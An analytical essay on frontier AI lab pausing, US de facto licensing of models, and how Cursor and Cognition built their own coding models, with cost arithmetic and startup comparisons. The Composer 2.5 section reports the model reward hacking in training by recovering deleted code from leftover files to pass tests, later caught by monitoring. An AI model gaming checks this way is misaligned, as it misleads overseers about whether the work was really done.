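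Suppose two labs are equally likely to reach a dangerous capability first. The careful lab would have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and the careless one 3%. If both race, the average risk is 2%. If only the careful lab stops, the risk rises to 3%. Anthropic argues that a careful lab's withdrawal can increase risk in this way.

However, the other lab may pause too. If both then use the time to reduce their risk to 1%, pausing is better whenever the chance of being followed is above 50%. The case for staying in the race also depends on the first lab really being safer. If its true risk is also 3%, staying in does not reduce the danger. Every leading lab has a reason to believe it is the careful one, but none can easily prove it.

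OpenAI's pause over Astra is some evidence that a lab can pause briefly without losing its position, since the company still released one of the strongest public models afterwards. A year-long pause would be very different, because the leading labs can be only a few months apart.

OpenAI now argues that labs need common rules, because a lab that holds back can fall behind its competitors. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises its proposal that developers show adequate safeguards before passing each agreed level of capability. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not specified the capability level or how to pass the check, and until labs agree on those details, they can support a joint pause without having to begin one.

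I find the argument against pausing alone plausible when a lab with close rivals is considering a long pause. It is a poor excuse for skipping a few weeks of testing, and it is strongest when a company also has the most to gain commercially from believing it.

### How the US government entered the decision

Governments can apply the same rule to several labs at once, which would address Anthropic's worry about pausing alone. In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) argues that the United States now has a licensing system for advanced models in practice, although the government calls it voluntary.

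Anthropic and OpenAI began letting a government centre test models before release in 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank. In June 2026 a presidential executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the government access the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly does not create a licence requirement, and Just Security points out that it couldn't lawfully create one without support from an existing or new law.

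On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the technology that foreigners can obtain, to bar foreigners from using Claude Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models for all users, presumably because it couldn't quickly check every user's nationality, and restored them on 1 July.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the government's action arbitrary. It says a report from Amazon about a way around the model's safeguards apparently prompted the action, and that the government had no formal test or agreed threshold for deciding what was too dangerous. Customers had already begun to rely on the model. The administration also had a poor relationship with Anthropic, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was acting out of concern for safety or hostility to the company. A report of a real weakness can justify quick action,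 but the government would need to explain why this report did.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The government had requested this rather than ordered it, but OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company whose model was already on sale. Stratfor warned that such limits could slow American companies and help Chinese competitors.

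The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August without publishing it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the group Protect Democracy has sued for information about it. The Information reported that in November the administration was still refusing to release any. Conner lists basic questions that remain open, including which models the framework covers and whether a company that takes part may still share its models with other governments.

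Secrecy makes it hard to tell who decides, what evidence they use and who can overrule them. A court could stop the government from enforcing a licence requirement that has no basis in law. But if a company agrees to a government request, the court has nothing to rule on, and few companies would want to challenge a government that can use export controls against them.

Critics disagree about the remedy. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues that the order set up much of what a good system needs but should have made it mandatory. The James Madison Institute fears that any administration would eventually use such a control point for political ends. The treatment of Anthropic makes that fear reasonable, though a published law with fixed criteria and a right of appeal would be harder to abuse than private pressure.

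Officials would also need a good way to choose which models to check. Training compute is easy to measure, but Tech Policy Press notes that more efficient methods can produce a dangerous model below a compute limit, and that later training can add new abilities without crossing it. Compute is therefore more useful for deciding which models to examine than which to block.

The secret framework offers little reassurance to a lab worried about losing its lead, because the lab can't see whether its competitors face the same conditions. The framework leaves out open models, including Chinese ones such as Kimi K3 and Qwen, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). An American lab that agrees to wait 30 days may therefore still lose customers to a model that anyone can download.

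## Product companies that later take up research

Open models such as Kimi take customers from the American labs, but product companies can also build on them. Such a company can download an open model, train it further for its own kind of work, and stop paying another lab to handle at least some of its customers' requests. Cursor and Cognition, which both sell tools that write software, have done this to a large extent.

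### From a rented model to a trained one

A product-first company usually starts by paying for another organisation's model through an API. Its own engineers build the harness, the software around the model that gives it files, tools and instructions. Once people use the product, the company can record which suggestions they accept, correct or reject. It can then build a test from real requests and use it to compare models on the work its customers do. With enough data and a good test, it can adapt an open-weight model. A few companies go on to train one from scratch.

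Most companies have no reason to go that far. But a company that only rents models still needs a good test, because otherwise it can't tell when a cheaper model would be good enough.

Cursor's founders began with a code editor, adapted from Microsoft's open-source VS Code, that ran largely on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Early on, they used customers' behaviour to train a small model that predicts a programmer's next edit. In September 2025 Cursor explained how it kept that model from interrupting people with bad guesses. An accepted suggestion could earn 0.75 points, a rejected one could lose 0.25, and making no suggestion would score zero. A suggestion would then have a positive average score only if its chance of acceptance was above 25%. The training relied on users' responses to suggestions, which a lab without the editor could not have collected. Cursor said the retrained model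 made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

The first Composer, a larger model that carries out whole programming tasks, appeared in October 2025. Customers could use it only inside Cursor, and the company would not say which model it had started from (Willison, 2025, *Composer*).

### How Cursor trained Composer 2

Cursor's research team was much more open about the next version. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the team compared several open models on coding knowledge, how well they predicted Cursor's own code, and how much they would cost to run. It chose Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token.

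The team first continued Kimi's pretraining on a large dataset, mostly code. To check that this was worth the money, it gave a smaller model three different amounts of the same training, then put each version through identical reinforcement learning. The versions that had become better at predicting code also received higher rewards afterwards.

Reinforcement learning on the full model came next. Composer 2 made several attempts at each task in a simulated Cursor session, with the same tools that customers' sessions use, and the training favoured the better attempts. Some rewards concerned manners more than correctness. For example, the model lost points for writing a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. It also lost points for effort, x, a weighted count of the text it wrote and the tools it used:

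**penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) ÷ (k(1 − q))**

The numbers k and q set the shape of the curve. If k is 1 and q is 2, going from one unit of effort to two raises the penalty by about 0.17, but going from ten to eleven raises it by less than 0.01. The model therefore learns to answer easy questions quickly without giving up on hard ones.

Cursor's team found that reinforcement learning improved both the average attempt by its Composer model and the best of several attempts. This suggests that the model learned to solve new problems, although some researchers think reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach.

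The team built a test called CursorBench from its own engineers' sessions. In one task, the model gets a short complaint that a program reports failure even after its retries succeed, and has to trace the fault to a bug in another tool. The median request is only 390 characters long, but the median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public tests.

| | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
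|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

Composer 2 improved on Kimi by 25 points on Cursor's own test but by less than nine on SWE-bench Multilingual. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, reports a score of 73.0 for Kimi on SWE-bench Multilingual, which would reduce the gain there to under one point. Specialised training should produce a larger gain on Cursor's test, but so would a close resemblance between that test and the training. Either way, the model was good at the work Cursor's engineers do, which may differ from the work of programmers at a bank or a hospital.

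Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2, an open model. Developers found Kimi's name in the product's configuration, according to TBPN Digest's *Cursor's Composer 2 is built on Kimi K2 with RL fine-tuning* (2026). Lee Robinson of Cursor then said that Kimi accounted for about a quarter of the compute in the final model. Adapting an open model is common practice, and Cursor was embarrassed because it had not disclosed doing so.

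### Composer 2.5 and the limits of a private test

For Composer 2.5, Cursor kept the same base model and trained it on 25 times as many artificial tasks. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one task in which an AI agent deletes a feature from a working program and Composer has to rebuild it. The program's existing tests check the result. The model sometimes cheated by recovering the deleted code from leftover files. Cursor says it caught these cases with monitoring tools.

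Handy AI's newsletter *Model Drop* reports that Cursor's own training used 85% of the compute for this version. If that figure and Robinson's both include the same Kimi model, Cursor's training compute nearly doubled between the two versions. DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents and second on cost per task.

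A company that writes its own test can keep it relevant, but outsiders learn about the test's faults only if the company reports them. The Composer 2 report said that CursorBench, Cursor's private test, completely avoided contamination, meaning test material that leaks into training. But in July 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* disclosed that an old copy of the company's code had accidentally gone into the new model's training data. Cursor left CursorBench out of the published results and began revising it.

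### Cognition and its SWE models

Cognition started in 2024 and sells Devin, an agent that takes on programming tasks with little supervision. Its SWE (software engineering) models began at Windsurf, a rival of Cursor, which released the first of them in May 2025. Cognition bought most of Windsurf's business two months later and released its own SWE-1.5 in October. Like the first Composer, SWE-1.5 was an open model with extra reinforcement learning, and Cognition did not name the base model.

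By November 2026, the origin of the base model had become a selling point. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) describes the new model as "fully American" and identifies its base as Inkling-Small, from Thinking Machines. Cognition probably emphasises this because its customers include NASA and the US Navy. For the first time, Cognition also added a training stage between the base model and reinforcement learning, as Cursor had done for Composer 2.

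SWE-2 Flash scored 20.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, up from 0.9% for its base model, and 24.0% on FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition's own test, up from 3.2%. The base model scored so low that some of the improvement may have come from learning to work as an agent at all. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 27.7% on FrontierCode, and Cognition deserves slight credit for publishing a table in which a competitor wins on its test. SWE-2, a Cognition model about ten times as large as SWE-2 Flash, scored almost the same as Flash on FrontierCode but higher on Terminal-Bench.

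Cognition plans to share the weights only with selected partners and researchers, because the model could help attackers. It therefore benefits from Thinking Machines' openness without being equally open itself. Arrow's worry about research that others use for free applies here, although Thinking Machines presumably wants its models to become a common starting point.

An adapted model also becomes outdated when its base model does. Thinking Machines launched Inkling 2 Small two days after Cognition released SWE-2 Flash. Cognition can repeat its training on a newer base, but it must pay for the training again.

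### When its own model pays for itself

Suppose a company charges $20 a month and pays a supplier $14 to answer each subscriber's requests. With its own model, it could answer them for $6, but the research, training and staff would cost $40 million a year. It would save $8 per subscriber each month, or $96 a year:

**break-even subscribers = yearly cost of the model ÷ yearly saving per subscriber**

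Dividing $40 million by $96 gives about 417,000 subscribers. With 100,000 subscribers, the company would save only $9.6 million and should keep renting. With a million, it would save $96 million, more than twice the cost of the model.

This calculation assumes that customers can't tell the two models apart. Suppose the company has 600,000 subscribers. It would have $43.2 million a year left if it rented a model and $60.8 million if it used its own. If its own model is worse and more than about 17% of subscribers leave, the advantage disappears. A company can limit this risk by using its own model for easy requests and a supplier's for hard ones, but then it saves less and needs more subscribers to break even.

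The supplier can also cut its price. If it charges $10 instead of $14, the saving falls to $4 a month and the break-even point doubles to about 833,000 subscribers. AI prices have often fallen faster than that within a year, so a project that looks sensible when it starts may be a waste by the time the model is ready. The company might still have been right to start, because the threat of leaving can help it negotiate a lower price.

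A supplier that launches a competing product is harder to plan for. It pays only what its model costs to run, so it can charge less than a company that pays the full $14. Training its own model protects the company better against a price war than against losing customers. If competition forces the monthly price down to $13 and all 600,000 subscribers stay, the company loses $7.2 million a year by renting a model but makes $10.4 million with its own. If two-thirds of the subscribers switch to the supplier instead, the company loses $2.4 million by renting and $23.2 million with its own model.

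Running costs were clearly one of Cursor's reasons for training Composer. Engineers from Cursor and Fireworks AI, which supplied some of the computing infrastructure, gave another in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. They argued that a model has limited room in its weights, so devoting all of it to software makes the model better at the job and cheaper to run. They also started from an open model to get something useful to customers quickly. Neither company's published training reports give the cost of the work, so outsiders cannot repeat this calculation with real figures.

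### When a supplier can cut off its customer

A product company can lose access to a supplier's model with little notice. In June 2025, while OpenAI was reportedly trying to buy Windsurf, Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude within days. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. OpenAI's purchase fell through. Google then hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers in a deal reportedly worth $2.4 billion, and Cognition bought the rest of the company.

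Cursor was in a stronger position, but it lacked the chips to train a leading model from scratch. In April 2026 it agreed to develop models with SpaceXAI, the AI business SpaceX gained when it absorbed Elon Musk's xAI. SpaceX could invest $10 billion in Cursor or buy it for $60 billion, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026). SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August. Cursor (2026) said the main benefit was access to the world's largest fleet of AI chips.

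The two companies had already trained Grok 4.5 together, using trillions of tokens (short pieces of text) from Cursor, including records of how programmers and AI agents worked together. They chose a broader mix of data than Composer's so that the model could also handle science, law and finance. Cursor reported that the model's successor, Grok 4.7, scored 1,695 on GDPval, a test of professional work, compared with 1,542 for GPT-6 Astra and 1,735 for Claude Fable 5.1. Cursor had begun as a customer of the leading labs and now had a model that could compete with theirs, though it had needed a new owner to achieve this.

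Two weeks after Cursor's sale to SpaceX, OpenAI cancelled its contract with Cursor under a clause that allowed this if Cursor changed hands. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says OpenAI could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, and cites Musk's admission under oath that xAI had broken them. OpenAI had some reason to worry, because some of Cursor's records presumably contained answers from OpenAI's models, which a competitor could learn from.

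OpenAI also had a commercial interest, because it sells Codex to the same programmers. IDC (2026), a market-research firm, expected the withdrawal to strengthen Codex. IDC also suggested that Anthropic kept supplying Cursor to gain access to SpaceX's computing capacity. A product company's supply can therefore depend on bargains that have little to do with its product.

OpenAI set a cutoff date of 12 November, then extended it. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the editor and adds protections for their output (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). Customers never lost access, but for three months they did not know whether they would.

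SpaceX renamed the Cursor editor Grok Build that same week. It kept the harness that had made Cursor popular, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. But Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, points out that developers had chosen Cursor partly because it didn't seem to favour any company's models. Grok Build still offers rivals' models. Its owner now has a reason to steer people towards Grok, and rivals have a reason to offer their best terms to other companies.

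### The case for building the model last

Latent Space's *The Agent Labs Thesis* argues that a company should build the product first and the model last. It uses "agent labs" for companies such as Cursor and Cognition, which mainly study and sell agents, and "model labs" for companies such as OpenAI, which mainly study and sell models. Its example of the opposite order is Magic, a startup that raised $100 million to develop its own model first.

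There are several arguments for building a product before taking up research. A company that already has users knows which problems are worth training on. It can combine the best models from several labs, which no lab would do for its customers. It can charge for finished work, perhaps $2,000 a month, whereas a chatbot subscription costs $20. Open models keep improving, so a company that waits to train its own can start from a better one and spend its money on reinforcement learning, where knowledge of a particular trade is most useful.

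The newsletter Latent Space is closely tied to the AI Engineer conferences, where it first used the term "agent lab" and which it promotes at the top of the article. People who build agent products are the natural audience for both, so its author has an interest in their success. The article also names only companies that were doing well, and some of its evidence is out of date. It cited OpenAI's use of only 28% of its compute for inference as a sign that the labs would neglect products. But that share rose to about half in 2025, and OpenAI later closed Sora partly to free chips for Codex.

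Critics can reply that a model maker can build the same application itself. It sees which uses of its API are growing, can train its next model to work with its own harness, and doesn't pay another company's profit margin. Jasper, which sold marketing text written largely by GPT-3, was valued at $1.5 billion in October 2022. ChatGPT appeared six weeks later and did much of the same work for free, and by the following summer Jasper was cutting staff.

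Coding has moved the same way. tbreak, a technology site in the United Arab Emirates, describes the market as three combined businesses, with SpaceX owning Cursor, OpenAI owning Codex and Anthropic owning Claude Code. When Cognition launched agents that can look after a software project for weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic were already selling similar ones, according to *Cognition launches Devin Bots to compete with OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet* (Shao, 2026). Latent Space accepted that its distinction would matter less if the labs' product teams became strong enough to get models of their own.

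Cognition is the best evidence that absorption isn't inevitable. *Do it all with Devin* (Cognition, 2026) reports that the company's run-rate revenue rose from $492 million in May 2026 to almost $900 million in September. By December it was over $1.4 billion, and the company had raised more than $3 billion from investors without being sold (Cognition, 2026). Rojas (2026) calculates in *Cognition raises over $3 billion, triples valuation to $78 billion* that the investment valued Cognition at three times its May valuation.

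That is about 55 times Cognition's yearly revenue at the current rate, so investors are paying mostly for future growth. The Information's *Inside Cognition's Booming Growth, High Cash Burn* reports that revenue is also surging at several other companies that sell AI applications, and its title indicates that Cognition is spending heavily. Because the market is growing fast, Cognition's growth doesn't show that it is keeping up with the labs. Citi has given Devin to 14,000 engineers and would find it fairly troublesome to switch. Such customers probably protect Cognition better than its SWE models do.

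The advice to build a product before taking up research seems sound. Cursor and Cognition both made better use of research money because they already knew what to train for. The claim that agent labs will remain a separate kind of company is much weaker, since Cursor, the article's leading example, now belongs to a model maker.

### Inflection, Adept and Character.AI

Three well-known startups tried to build a leading model and a product at the same time. Inflection made Pi, a friendly chatbot, Adept was developing an agent to operate office software, and Character.AI let people talk to invented characters. In 2024 all three made licence-and-hire deals, in which a large company licenses a startup's technology and hires its leading staff without buying the startup. The amounts below come mostly from press reports.

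| | Raised before the deal | Partner | Reported payment | Afterwards |
|---|---:|---|---:|---|
| Inflection | $1.5 billion | Microsoft, March 2024 | $650 million | Sold AI services to businesses |
| Adept | $415 million | Amazon, June 2024 | $330 million | Kept a small team working on agents |
| Character.AI | $190 million | Google, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Kept its app and used more outside models |

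Most of Inflection's 70 or so employees left for Microsoft, including two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $620 million for a non-exclusive licence, which let Inflection go on using and selling its own technology, and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection used the money to repay its investors, who reportedly got slightly more than they had put in.

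A company that hires a startup's staff instead of buying the startup can get the people it wants within days, without taking on the startup's debts, leases or unwanted products. It may also avoid the long review that competition authorities give to mergers. However, Britain's regulator decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection counted as a merger, although it allowed the deal because Inflection was a minor competitor.

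Adept said it gave up trying to build both general models and a product for businesses because continuing would have meant spending much of its attention on raising money for the models. Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users, yet it also decided to rely more on other organisations' models so that it could put more into its product. Pi had about a million daily users and was free. None of the three had nearly enough income to train a new leading model every year, and customers had no reason to wait while they looked for the money.

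The three companies failed to different degrees, however. Google's payment valued Character.AI at about two and a half times its previous price, so its investors did well. Google wanted Noam Shazeer back, and few startups have a founder whom a large company values so highly. The payments are better evidence of how much Microsoft, Amazon and Google wanted these researchers than of whether the businesses could have survived.

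Timing also separates these companies from Cursor. When Character.AI began in 2021, no downloadable model was good enough for its product, so its founders had to train one. Cursor could start from Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot had already paid to train. Inflection's founders might also have started from an existing model if a suitable one had been available.

### The companies missing from the comparison

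S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026) revisited 14 startups that had been front-runners in early 2024, most of them model developers. Nine had stalled, judging by their valuations, and rivals had overtaken them. Three of the ten best funded had gone bankrupt, lost their main staff to another company or shrunk to very little. Meanwhile, the valuation of Anysphere, which makes Cursor, rose from $2.6 billion to $29.3 billion over 2025.

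This comparison does not show that starting with a product is safer, because the two groups of companies were selected differently. S&P Global chose its companies in 2024 and then tracked what happened to them, including the failures. Cursor and Cognition get attention in 2026 because they succeeded. If 100 startups had built coding tools on rented models in 2023 and two had become huge, a study of only those two would find that the method always works. Jasper is one of the few failures large enough for people to remember. Most small companies that rented a model and ran out of customers closed without anyone writing about it.

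S&P Global's method also has a weakness, because a company that started out overpriced may have a flat valuation while its sales grow. A fair comparison would require sorting every AI company funded in the same year by whether it began with a model or a product, and following them all for at least five years. It would also need a rule for classifying companies that are sold. Cursor's investors and staff presumably regard a $60 billion sale as a success, but it would count as a failure in a study of whether product companies can stay independent of the model makers.
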